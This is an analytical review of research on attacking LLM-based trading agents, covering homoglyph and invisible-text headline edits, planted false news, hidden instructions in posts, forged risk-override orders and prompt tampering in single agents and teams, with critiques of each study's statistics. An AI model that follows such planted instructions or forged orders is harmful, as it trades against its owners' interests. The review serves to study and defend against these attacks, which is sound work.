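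A larger problem is that one changed trade alters every later one. If an attack cancels a purchase, the account has a different amount of cash the next day, so it buys different amounts for the rest of the test. The final loss combines the original mistake with months of good or bad luck. The best and worst cases came a day apart near the start of the test, which fits this explanation because a change made then had more than a year to grow. The two attacks may also share their worst case because both changed the same Tesla trade, which led to the same later trades.

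Averaging thousands of runs does not fully solve this problem, because the researchers compared every run with the same clean run over the same 14 months. If the clean run was lucky, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return. A useful control would be to change one decision at random, without an attack, and measure how much the final return falls. Xie and colleagues used random word changes as a control of this kind, but Rizvani and colleagues report none for returns. Without it, the average loss of 3 to 4 points is evidence that a single bad day can have lasting effects, but not a reliable estimate of how much being misled lowers returns.

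They also report that look-alike characters changed a decision in 100% of the runs. This should be read with care, because a program that acts only when its score crosses a threshold should ignore many small changes, as it does in the example above. The figure makes more sense if it counts any decision that differed later in the run, including those that differed only because the account's state already differed.

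### Comparing ten models

Rizvani and colleagues then repeated the experiment with nine other models in place of FinBERT. The table shows the clean return for each version of the program, the effect of each attack on the reading of headlines, and the share of days on which the attack affected the program's trading. (The model that the researchers call "4o-mini-high" is probably OpenAI's o4-mini-high.)

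| Model | Clean return | Matching accuracy lost to look-alikes (points) | Days affected by look-alikes | Headlines reversed by invisible text | Days affected by invisible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 8.32 | 8.3% | 40.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 44.50 | 44.5% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 48.59 | 48.6% | 86.4% | 51.2% |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 58.73 | 58.7% | 80.7% | 61.0% |
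| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 58.93 | 58.9% | 45.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 75.28 | 75.3% | 46.0% | 76.1% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 79.22 | 79.2% | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 79.70 | 79.7% | 85.0% | 80.6% |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 80.41 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 89.14 | 100.0% | 65.6% | 77.3% |

OpenAI's o3 was the most robust model. It still matched 88.4% of headlines correctly when they contained look-alike characters, and invisible text reversed fewer of its sentiment scores than any other model's. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning ability, which they say let it recognize and correct for the Cyrillic letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro and GPT-5 are also reasoning models and both lost more than 40 points of matching accuracy. Invisible text still reversed o3's sentiment scores for four in ten headlines and made the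 model more confident in its scores.

FinLLaMA earned more than o3 without an attack (19.5% compared with 16.8%) but was less robust. One attack with look-alike characters changed FinLLaMA's return by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for o3. If all of those changes were losses, o3 would have the higher expected return only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months were above about 80%. This comparison assumes the reported returns are reliable, and there are reasons to doubt that.

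For nine of the ten models, the share of days affected by look-alikes equals the loss of matching accuracy to the first decimal place. Accuracy is a share of headlines, but the share of affected days should also depend on how many headlines each day had, how strong their sentiment was and how close the score was to the threshold, so nine matches would be a remarkable coincidence. Rizvani and colleagues do not explain the matches, and it is unclear whether they counted the affected days in separate simulations or derived them from the accuracy figures.

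The results for invisible text have the opposite problem, because the share of days affected has little to do with how the attack changed each model's reading. Invisible text reversed 86.4% of o3 Pro's scores and 46.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, yet it supposedly affected 51.2% of days for o3 Pro and 76.1% for GPT-4o-mini, whose average sentiment rose by only 0.02. For every model except FinBERT, the share of days affected is instead slightly above the figure for look-alikes, an attack on a different step of the program. FinBERT's 77.3% doesn't seem comparable with the other models' figures, since it matches the share of runs in which the return fell.

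None of this casts doubt on the tests of how the models read individual headlines, which show that many models misread altered text, that models differ widely, and that finance models are no safer than general ones. But the return figures for the nine additional models need independent confirmation. The researchers have released their code but not the headlines, which they licensed from Refinitiv.

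The comparison has other limits. The commercial models were the versions available in July and August 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors. The newer models may also have seen news from the test period during training, which the 2020 version of FinBERT could not have. The differences in clean returns come from a single 14-month period, so they are weak evidence that finance models earn more in general.

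### Who could alter a headline

An attacker in this experiment knows only one of the ten stocks and nothing about the program's internal settings. In that respect, the attack is far more practical than ChameleonAttack, which needs the model's parameters. It also takes few changes, since the 6,012 headlines average about 1.4 per stock per day and many days probably had just one to alter.

Controlling that headline is the difficult part, because it takes a dishonest publisher or an intruder somewhere along the feed, and Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a large news vendor very unlikely. The attack also requires that any text cleaning along the way leave the altered characters intact. The researchers assume it does, citing their own software checks and a survey of practitioners, but a module they wrote to reverse the Cyrillic substitutions stopped that version of the attack.

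Someone who can only post online is in a much weaker position. Look-alike characters hide only the headline or post that contains them, so the genuine news still reaches the program. Invisible text might be more useful to an outsider if the program collects posts from the open web and does not remove hidden words. But the program would average the post with that day's unaltered headlines. Rizvani and colleagues tested a stronger attack, in which every headline about the company that day contained the hidden phrase, so their results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with invisible text. In the tweet experiments, too, adding a post worked less well than replacing one.

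## Experiments that feed invented news to a single agent

Outsiders can publish false headlines even if they cannot alter genuine ones. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena measured how often one planted message changes the decisions of the one-call GPT-4o-mini trader from the first section. They ran about 10,000 trials on 15 US stocks, from Apple and Exxon Mobil to smaller companies such as the AI cloud provider Nebius.

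### How the test worked

The agent owned no shares in the main test. The researchers first recorded its decision for each stock on a single trading day without a planted message. It chose HOLD for ten stocks and BUY for five. They then added a planted message to the news and asked for a new decision, repeating this ten times for each pairing of message and stock. They wrote 25 messages containing false information and, for comparison, 20 that gave the model instructions.

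The any-change rate counts changes in the action or the number of shares, but not in the prices at which the agent planned to close the position. Some share changes could be trivial, but in 95.1% of the successful trials the action itself changed, for example from HOLD to SELL. In the rest, the order changed by at least 67 shares.

The researchers recorded the clean decisions at temperature 0, the setting that controls the model's randomness, and ran the attacks at 0.1. Their control, the 150 clean repetitions that produced no changes, also ran at 0.1. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash changed its buy, hold or sell recommendation in about one in ten identical re-runs in a test described in Klement's newsletter post *Flippin' heck*. If the GPT-4o-mini agent had varied that much, randomness could have produced most of its apparent responses to instructions.

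### False information compared with instructions

| Planted message | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A single false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected pieces of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that sentiment has shifted, without facts | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
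| An instruction that claims authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| An instruction to disregard or replace earlier ones | 16.9% |
| An instruction to bypass the agent's limits | 8.9% |
| An instruction to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All instructions** | **13.8%** |

False information changed decisions 4.5 times as often as instructions did. The agent has no tools, so instructions to misuse tools could not work as intended. Excluding those instructions raises the rate for instructions to 16.2% and lowers the ratio to 3.8. Wang and Saxena argue that instructions work less often because, unlike false news, they have to override the agent's goal of trading with the trend.

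The gap between false news and instructions held for all 15 stocks, but the researchers tested only simple instructions, which they based on familiar patterns and did not refine. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena cite success rates for adaptive instruction attacks of 63% on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. Those tests did not involve trading, so they don't establish that better instructions would match false news here. But the 14% rate for simple instructions is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve with better ones.

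The two groups also overlap, because the selected-evidence messages, which count as false information, include an instruction to consider only the evidence they list. Leaving them out would raise the average for false information to about 64%, so they do not account for the gap.

In the main test, the planted item also carried a label marking it as adversarial, which no real attacker would include. The researchers later took 12 of their most effective event messages, removed the label and put each one at the top of the news for three stocks. The success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, so the main figures may understate the effect of false news in an ordinary feed, although the change of position could account for some of the rise. False news also misled other companies' models in the same test. The researchers did not repeat the instruction attacks without the label, so the gap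 between false news and instruction attacks in an ordinary feed is unknown.

### Events that changed the most decisions

A second test, on the next trading day, used 22 short posts, each about a different event. The researchers ran each post three times on each of the 15 stocks.

| Kind of event | Events tested | Decisions changed | Lowest and highest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 4 | 67% | 29% to 87% |
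| Executives, insiders and short sellers | 4 | 64% | 44% to 78% |
| Takeovers, buybacks and other corporate actions | 5 | 58% | 40% to 78% |
| Options and market structure | 2 | 54% | 36% to 73% |
| Economic data | 1 | 49% | 49% |
| Earnings and analysts | 4 | 46% | 22% to 71% |
| Vague narrative | 2 | 26% | 22% to 29% |

Effects varied widely within categories. Among the regulatory stories, a rumor about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an SEC investigation changed 29%. Good news also changed more decisions than its opposite. Earnings above expectations changed 71% of decisions, and earnings below them changed only 22%. A rumor of a friendly takeover changed 78%, compared with 40% for a report that the government would block a merger.

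Wang and Saxena attribute this to the agent's lack of a position, since it can buy after good news but has nothing to sell after bad news. A category's average therefore depends partly on how many good and bad events the researchers put in it, so the ranking of categories is less informative than it looks.

Most changes went in the direction the message implied. In 474 (87%) of the 543 successful trials in the event test, the agent took the intended action, BUY after good news or SELL after bad. In another 60, the agent canceled a planned purchase after bad news but did not sell. Nine changes went the opposite way.

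Vague narratives changed the agent's decisions less often, and 52% of the changes matched the intended action. The researchers conclude that such messages are equally likely to push the agent in either direction, but their counts don't support this. The narrative messages produced about 23 changes, of which about 12 matched the intended action and 11 did not. At most nine of those 11 can have gone the opposite way, because the whole event test contained only nine such changes. The others must have been canceled purchases.

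### What the agent was about to do

A false indicator panel changed 91% of decisions that would otherwise have been HOLD but only 12% of those that would have been BUY. According to Wang and Saxena, the agent is more vulnerable when it would otherwise hold, because a false panel can create a trade but cannot contradict a purchase that the real indicators support.

A simpler explanation is that the panels were bullish, and an agent already about to buy has no reason to change its decision when it reads that the price will rise. The 12% figure does not show that the agent would resist a panel predicting a falling price.

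The results for single false facts fit the same explanation. These facts changed 100% of would-be purchases and 69% of would-be holds. The examples the researchers discuss are bad news, which more directly contradicts a decision to buy than a decision to hold. An experiment would need to test good and bad versions of each message against both decisions to separate the effect of the agent's state from the effect of the message's direction.

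The any-change measure causes a similar problem when the agent already owns the stock. In a smaller test on five stocks, false messages changed 58% of decisions when the agent had no position and none when it already held the stock. In the second case, the agent was going to sell even without an attack, so bad news could not change its decision, and the researchers do not treat the zero as resistance.

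Some successes may not involve a trade, because a switch from HOLD to SELL would count as a success even if no order followed. The agent's standing instructions describe SELL as a way to close a position, and in the main test it had no position to close. The researchers write elsewhere as though the agent could open a short position, but they do not say which reading their results assume.

False news changed 70% of the agent's decisions on five stocks when its owner's settings told it to trade aggressively, compared with 55% on a medium setting and 28% on a conservative one. On the conservative setting, false news changed none of the decisions on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but it still changed 70% of decisions on the two it would have bought.

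Success in the main test ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. The agent's clean decision explains part of that range. Success averaged 68% for the ten stocks with a clean decision of HOLD and 48% for the five with BUY, although Microsoft was a HOLD. Some decisions may also have been close to changing anyway. The three stocks most affected by false information, Amazon, Netflix and Nebius, also accounted for about two-thirds of the successful instruction attacks.

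### Signs of credibility

Wang and Saxena reworded five false claims to find out which words mattered, and tested each claim on one stock. In a claim about a chief executive's arrest, removing either the source or the urgent language cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Across the claims, hedging, such as calling a report unconfirmed, lowered success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence it can verify.

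The result is striking, but the test was very small. Each version of a claim ran five times on a single stock, so the fall from 100% to 0% is a fall from five successes to none. The edits may also have changed what the report claimed. An arrest with no date might be old news that the share price already reflects, and the researchers count a halt in trading as a source detail, although it is a separate event. A cautious human trader would also give less weight to an undated, unsourced report. The agent's weakness is that it cannot check whether a source is real, so an attacker can simply invent one.

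In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) added articles written by a language model to a collection of 17.4 million news articles. Three forecasting programs searched the collection to estimate the probability of real events, using 500 questions whose answers were already known. One planted article per question moved 56% of the forecasts from one side of 50% to the other, and the publisher named on the article made no difference.

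Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent weighs sources that a forecaster ignores. That is possible, but Lu used different and smaller models, and changing a publisher's name is a milder edit than deleting a claim's source, so both results can be correct.

The trading agent did check whether a report concerned the right company. False news that named a different company changed only 7% of its decisions. Most of these changes involved related businesses. For example, false news about other technology companies changed about a third of its decisions on Nvidia.

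### Misinformation that adapts to the agent

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind ChameleonAttack, tested subtler messages on a more complex agent. Its program starts with a real news report and changes a detail, such as a figure, the cause of an event or the company involved. It keeps only versions that stay close to the original and that a detector is unlikely to flag. After each round, it favors the kinds of change that have already altered the agent's decisions.

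The agent traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. Unlike the GPT-4o-mini trader, it has a memory and searches a store of news before deciding, so a false report has an effect only if the search finds it. The program added false reports every day, and they made up 69% of what the agent retrieved. The agent acted differently than it did without the false reports on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%).

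The evidence that adaptation helps is thin. The attack changed 16 decisions with feedback from the agent and 13 without it. AutoRedTeamer, a general-purpose attack program that the researchers adapted to financial news, also changed 13. Liu, Yu and colleagues do not report repeating the clean run to see how much the agent's decisions vary without an attack. If they varied as much as those of the Gemini model in Klement's account, about six would differ between clean runs. The 60 decisions also depend on one another, because a false report that enters the agent's memory can affect its choices on later days.

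The program plants news and also edits the agent's instructions to give it a bias, such as overconfidence or an excessive fear of losses. Editing the instructions requires inside access. Without those edits, the attack changed 14 decisions, or 23.33%.

The changed decisions made little difference to the agent's return, which was 22.27% under attack and 23.50% without it. The three attacks that the researchers used for comparison raised the return to between 40% and 53%. The drop of about one percentage point under the researchers' own attack came from a single run and could easily be chance, though they treat it as supporting evidence of harm. They also gave the agent a summary of recent and similar past price patterns, which reduced the number of changed decisions to 11.

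The experiments differ in almost every respect, so their two headline rates don't show that simple false news works more than twice as well as adaptive misinformation.

| | Wang and Saxena | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and period | 15 stocks on one day | Bitcoin over 60 days |
| Agent | One model call, no memory | News search and memory |
| False content | Mostly blunt claims, one at a time | Small changes to real reports, added daily |
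| Delivery | Always part of the request | Only if the agent's search finds it |
| Attacker's access | Can only publish | Sees decisions and edits instructions |
| What counts as success | Action or number of shares changes | Action changes |
| Success rate | 61.7% | 26.67% |

The difference in content could matter most. A report of a chief executive's arrest gives a trader an obvious reason to act, while a slightly wrong revenue figure may not justify a different trade even if the agent believes it.

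### Whether acting on false news is a mistake

A trader who believes a company's chief executive has been arrested should probably sell. On this view, the experiments measure how well an agent responds to news. An agent that ignored all news would score 0% and would be useless for trading on it.

Wang and Saxena largely accept this and attribute the failure to the lack of any check before the agent acts. They point out that a person who saw the same report might hesitate, look for a second source or be away from the screen, and that handing the decision to an agent removes these delays.

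A high "attack success" rate in these experiments does not show that the agent is worse than other readers at judging truth, since a good agent would respond the same way to a true report. The agent's reasoning may be sound while the system around it is unsafe.

But the event test also contains evidence of poor judgment that the researchers do not discuss. A rumor that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a company's drug changed 80% of decisions, and a report that the agency had rejected one changed 71%. None of the 15 companies, which include Netflix, Exxon Mobil and Dell, is a drug maker. A trader who knew what these companies sell would doubt such news without checking a second source. These cases therefore can't be explained by the claim that the agent merely responds correctly to news it has reason to believe.

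Neither experiment tested people on the same messages, so it is unclear whether agents are more gullible than people or just faster to act. A person would plausibly have paused, though people did sell Emulex shares on the false press release of 2000, as three newer language models did when Wang and Saxena showed them the same release. False financial news also targets people, and the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* (2025) describes a study that found it increasing, especially after the 2016 US election.

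### What the controls leave open

The 150 clean repetitions rule out random variation, but they contained no added text, so some decisions might change simply because the news is longer. A better control would add a neutral passage of the same length. Lu used such a control and found that five planted articles moved the average forecast by 13 to 22 percentage points more than neutral articles did.

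Wang and Saxena acknowledge the gap but say their wording test fills it. The effect disappeared when they kept the message but removed its signs of credibility, so they argue that extra text cannot be the cause. Five runs on one stock are weak evidence, but other results from the same study support their argument. False reports about the wrong company changed 7% of decisions, and instructions to misuse tools the agent lacked changed 6.7%. A neutral passage might be expected to change about as many. If so, extra text explains only about a ninth of the 61.7%, though it could explain half of the 13.8% for instructions.

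The agent is also minimal and cannot search for a second report, look up a filing or remember whether a source was wrong last week. The 61.7% figure therefore describes an agent that cannot check what it reads. The researchers chose a simple design for speed and cost, and so that any weakness would come from the model's decision rather than other parts of a larger system. They also tested teams of agents, some of which were much harder to mislead.

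The single trading date is a bigger limitation than the number of trials suggests, because the 3,750 trials with false information are repeated tests of only 15 situations. In none of those situations was the clean decision SELL. The uncertainty estimates account for the repetition by counting stocks rather than trials. Two of the false facts changed every decision on all 15 stocks, but the estimated share of vulnerable stocks still ranges from 78% to 100%. Even that range assumes that the stocks are independent, although they all traded in the same market on the same day.

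Other results in the study suggest that the date matters. The agent planned to hold Amazon and Tesla in the main test but to buy both on the date used in the trading-style test. The 12 most effective posts in the event test averaged about 71% across 15 stocks, but the 12 event messages in the labeling test reached only 34% on three stocks with the label attached. Wang and Saxena reply that the gap between false information and instructions is too large for sampling error to explain. Their argument is convincing for the gap, but not for the exact rates or the ranking of stocks.

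A real news feed also contains many more items than the agent saw in the main test, so the researchers added between 12 and 240 extra headlines for Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia to see whether other news would weaken the effect of a false report. The false report changed the decision in all 60 trials. This supports only the claim that a false report keeps its effect among unrelated headlines. It does not support the researchers' conclusion that limiting the number of items in a feed would fail to protect an agent, because a limit could keep the false report out altogether.

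The extra headlines were general market news, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 12, and none contradicted the false report. Wang and Saxena say that conflicting news about the same company would be a stronger test, which they leave to future work. Such news can arrive quickly. The first clear denial of the hoax AP tweet came about two minutes after it, so an agent that read the feed later could have seen both the tweet and the denial.

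## Experiments on teams of agents

An agent working alone has only its own judgment to catch a false report. In experiments on teams, other agents have sometimes amplified a false report and sometimes noticed that it didn't fit the rest of the evidence.

### How teams combine opinions

Na and colleagues attacked a team modeled on TradingAgents, the simulated trading firm described in the first section. As in the original, reports pass from four analysts to two opposing researchers and then to a trader, but a single risk manager makes the final decision. Only the analysts read outside text, so a planted article can affect that decision only through what an analyst writes about it.

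Other experiments use smaller teams, which combine opinions in four main ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. A central aggregator collects reports from several analysts and weighs them together. In a debate, the analysts read and respond to one another's views before a trader decides. In a vote, each analyst picks an action and the majority wins.

### Attacks on each role

Na and colleagues tested their full team of agents on Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin for the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026. The analysts used GPT-4.1-mini, and the trader and the risk manager used the larger GPT-4.1. In one attack, the researchers replaced a tenth of the news articles with invented ones. In another, they added hidden instructions to a tenth of the social media posts. The other three attacks need inside access, because they change an agent's prompt or the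 input it receives from the rest of the team. The table shows targeted success rates.

| Attack | Agent attacked | Access needed | Target SELL | Target BUY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented articles | News analyst | Publishing | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions in posts | Social media analyst | Publishing | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Prompt to argue for the target whatever the evidence | Researcher | Inside | 41.9% | 53.3% |
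| Prompt to do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | Trader | Inside | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Forged order to suspend the risk rules | Risk manager | Inside | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager makes the final decision, so no later agent can correct it. Na and colleagues do not conclude that this role is unusually easy to fool, because their attack also used privileged access and a forged order. A typical successful attack left the account's final balance unchanged.

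The attack on the trader had the lowest success rate, although the trader is only one step from the end. The risk manager may have rejected some of the corrupted proposals, but the researchers did not test this. The attack was also harder because it had to turn BUY into SELL or SELL into BUY, while the others could also succeed by changing a HOLD. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* pairs the same five attacks with the same four roles, uses six technology stocks, and reports weaknesses in every role too.

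Success rates differed widely between assets, which the averages do not show. Without an attack, the team chose BUY for Microsoft on 39 of the 61 days and never chose it for Tesla. Invented articles aimed at BUY succeeded on 12 of 22 attackable days for Microsoft (55%) but on only 3 of 61 for Tesla (5%). When the target was SELL, they succeeded on 9 of 16 days for Tesla (56%) and 6 of 58 for Microsoft (10%). For both stocks, the articles worked better when they pushed the team in the direction it already favored. Nvidia fits this pattern, but Apple does not.

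Random variation could produce the same pattern. A team that usually sells Tesla may switch from HOLD to SELL on some days because its answers vary from run to run. Na and colleagues repeated their attacks three times on 50 of the 305 combinations of asset and day, and the success rates differed between repetitions by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But they report no repeats of the clean run, so it is unclear how many of the successes with planted text would have happened without it.

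### More planted text

The researchers also raised the share of poisoned items, with BUY as the target.

| Share of items poisoned | Invented articles | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| 80% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

The content of planted text seems to matter more than the amount. Planting eight times as many invented articles raised the success rate by only about 60%, and a similar increase in hidden instructions made almost no difference. For Microsoft, the rate for invented articles fell from 55% to 36%. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tested AutoRedTrader on a single Bitcoin agent. One of the attacks they used for comparison supplied 73% of what the agent retrieved, the largest share of any attack, but changed only 15% of its decisions, the smallest share.

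### Votes, chains and central agents

Na and colleagues cut the team to three analysts, who cover prices, social media and news, to compare ways of combining their opinions. They tested a vote, a chain, a central agent that weighs all three reports, and a hybrid in which the analysts revise their reports after reading one another's. They ran every version on GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The table shows the results for planted text.

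| Model and target | Attack | Vote | Hybrid | Chain | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SELL | Invented articles | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, SELL | Hidden instructions | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, BUY | Invented articles | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1, BUY | Hidden instructions | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3, SELL | Invented articles | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
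| Qwen3, SELL | Hidden instructions | 11.3% | 15.5% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3, BUY | Invented articles | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3, BUY | Hidden instructions | 68.6% | 85.7% | 65.5% | 86.0% |

The Qwen3 figures for BUY are less reliable than they look because Qwen3 chose BUY on most days even without an attack, which left only 45 to 106 days that could be attacked.

Voting with GPT-4.1 blocked almost all attacks aimed at SELL, but 44.2% of attacks aimed at BUY succeeded. When a false article persuades the news analyst to vote BUY, the attack fails if the other two analysts vote HOLD, but BUY wins a majority if either of them already favors it. At least one honest analyst favored BUY on 44.6% of the attackable days, which is close to the attack's success rate. Honest votes for SELL were presumably much rarer.

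Voting also protects less when most of the analysts are corrupted. When the researchers corrupted two of the three, the success rate of planted text aimed at BUY rose to 68.7%.

Na and colleagues summarize the arrangements with a signal-preservation score, which estimates how much of a corrupted report survives until the decision:

score = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

Here k is the number of extra stages that combine or revise reports before the decision, and p is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it does not. The central agent scores 1, the chain 0.5, the hybrid 0.33 and the vote 0. The formula assumes that every extra stage weakens a false report and that a vote discards it. The assumption about votes did not hold for attacks aimed at BUY. The assumption about extra stages did not hold with Qwen3, where revision in the hybrid seems to have spread false articles aimed at SELL.

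Across the four arrangements, the score correlates with the average success rate at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. This is weak support because the researchers devised the score after seeing the results, and with only four points, unrelated numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.85 in either direction about 15% of the time. The averages also include an attack on the price analyst's prompt, which requires inside access. For planted text alone, the four GPT-4.1 rows in the table average 12% for the hybrid, 21% for the central agent, 24% for the vote and 26% for the chain. This order is unrelated to the score.

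The difference between teams and a single agent is clearer. Across all the attacks aimed at BUY, including the one on the price analyst, the success rate was 70% against a single GPT-4.1 agent and between 29% and 48% against the teams. With Qwen3, it was 88% against a single agent and between 60% and 82% against the teams.

### Aggregation and debate

Wang and Saxena found a much larger gap between team arrangements. They made the GPT-4o-mini trader from the previous section the last agent in three teams. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the aggregated team, three analysts report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader. In the debate team, three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader reads the full record.

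The researchers chose one example of each of their five kinds of false information and tested each example five times on each of eight stocks. They counted only changes of action, not changes in the number of shares.

| Planted message | Single agent | Chain | Aggregated team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A claimed shift in sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
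| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| False technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |
| **Average against the team's own clean decision** | | **31%** | **10%** | **84%** |

The last row is the fairer comparison because it measures each team against its own clean decision. The main averages measure every team against the single agent's clean decision, so a team that rarely trades could look robust without filtering anything. Switching to each team's own clean decision changes little for the aggregated team but makes the debate team look worse than the single agent.

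Key words from the false story appeared in an intermediate agent's report in every run, for all three teams. Wang and Saxena conclude that the trader filters out the story by declining to act on a hedged summary. But a report that calls an arrest unconfirmed would still contain the key words, so the earlier agents may have done much of the filtering by adding the doubt.

The researchers think debate fails because it makes one false message look like a consensus. To exploit this, they added a false claim that analysts unanimously agreed to sell. The attack's success rate rose by only 3 percentage points against the debate team, compared with 17 against the single agent. The debate team's rate could not rise much further, because the message already changed 97% of its decisions without the added claim. A message of the same kind changed only 20% of decisions in the main team test, which used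 a different set of stocks. Such a large difference suggests that the rates in the table depend heavily on the choice of stocks.

The 9% for the aggregated team should also be read with caution, because the study's standard procedure labeled the planted messages as adversarial, and an analyst could have passed that warning on. The central agent in Na and colleagues' test saw no such label and did not pass its output to a separate trader. It followed planted text on up to 33% of attackable days with GPT-4.1 and up to 86% with Qwen3.

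### Hostile social media posts

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how far hostile posts shift a team's forecasts, not how often they change its decisions. The team of agents traded Apple shares in a backtest of November 2021. It had one analyst each for social media, news and company finances, and a coordinator that combined their views. The researchers planted strongly negative posts, making up 15% to 75% of what the social media analyst read.

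The table compares a single agent with this team and three variants of it. The first variant has two coordinators instead of one. The second also has two, but one is told to look only for good signs and the other only for bad ones. The third has three coordinators with overlapping duties and gives less weight to any that disagrees with the rest. Shifts are measured against the clean run, and a more negative shift means a more pessimistic final forecast. The ranges cover all five shares of planted posts.

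| Arrangement | Forecast shift, GPT-4o-mini | Forecast shift, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in monthly return, GPT-4o-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −1.46 to −1.90 | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.55 to −0.87 | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.63 to −0.94 | −0.3 to −2.4 |
| Good-news and bad-news coordinators | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.29 to −0.41 | −0.1 to −1.3 |
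| Three overlapping coordinators | −0.31 to −0.41 | −0.25 to −0.34 | +0.1 to −1.1 |

With both models, every team's forecast moved less than the single agent's. The forecasts only partly support Sua and colleagues' description of the ranking of the arrangements as stable across the two models. A second coordinator reduced the shift with GPT-4o-mini and slightly increased it with Qwen at four of the five poisoning levels. The design with good-news and bad-news coordinators barely reduced the shift with GPT-4o-mini.

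Adding any posts at all may cause some of the shift. Posts with random sentiment made the social media analyst more optimistic with GPT-4o-mini and more pessimistic with Qwen, though much less so than the negative posts did. The returns are weaker evidence than the forecasts, because they cover one stock over one month, and the models may have memorized its prices. The researchers note that sustained bad news could have different effects in a falling market.

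### What inside access adds

*TradeTrap* shows how much damage an attacker can do from inside the system. It tests an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which follows a fixed sequence. Neither is a team with roles. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in a one-month backtest.

The largest loss came from false information about an agent's own holdings. The procedural agent always saw that it still owned shares, however many it sold, so it kept selling. It built up a huge short position while prices rose and lost 61% of its money. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in one stock and kept buying it. It earned 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without an attack, but took more risk. A different attack rewrote the adaptive agent's prompt to reverse its trading signals. Its return fell to 0.9%, and its trades rose from 47 to 391.

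These results provide little evidence about planted news, because the attacks all depend on inside access. One *TradeTrap* experiment uses fake news, but it replaces text in the agent's own feed instead of adding a public post. The adaptive agent earned 5.3% with the fake news and 11.6% with genuine news. The procedural agent earned 5.8% with fake news, compared with about 1% in the study's clean runs of procedural agents, so its result does not show harm.

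### Why two studies disagree about hidden instructions

Hidden instructions worked slightly better than invented news in Na and colleagues' tests. In Wang and Saxena's tests, instructions changed only 14% of decisions, while false information changed 62%. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Wang and Saxena tested instructions only on a single agent, not on their teams.

The advantage of instructions over invented articles in Na and colleagues' role test is also uncertain. If the two attacks were equally effective, gaps as large as those observed would arise by chance about 5% of the time when the target was SELL and about 25% of the time when it was BUY. Invented articles did better once the poisoned share of items reached 40%. In the tests of the four arrangements, instructions beat invented articles in all eight comparisons with GPT-4.1 but in only four of eight with Qwen3.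 The advantage may therefore be real for GPT-4.1 when a tenth of the items are poisoned, but it does not hold generally.

The different measures of success explain little of the conflict. In Wang and Saxena's event test, false news changed 55% of decisions when any change was counted, and 48% of all trials ended in the action the message implied. A stricter measure would lower their figure for false news, but not to 20%.

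The choice of model probably does not explain the low rate for invented news either. Na and colleagues ran their analysts on GPT-4.1-mini, which Wang and Saxena also tested as a single agent. False news changed 70% of its decisions in that test, although Wang and Saxena used their most effective messages.

Dilution is a better explanation if it means competing evidence, not just more headlines. Wang and Saxena's false report kept its effect among 240 unrelated headlines. In Na and colleagues' team, the false articles competed with genuine coverage and reports from three other analysts. The false articles also kept the numerical sentiment ratings of the articles they replaced, so a false report of excellent earnings could carry a lukewarm rating. Wang and Saxena's chain and aggregated team cut the success of false news to about the levels in Na and colleagues' study.

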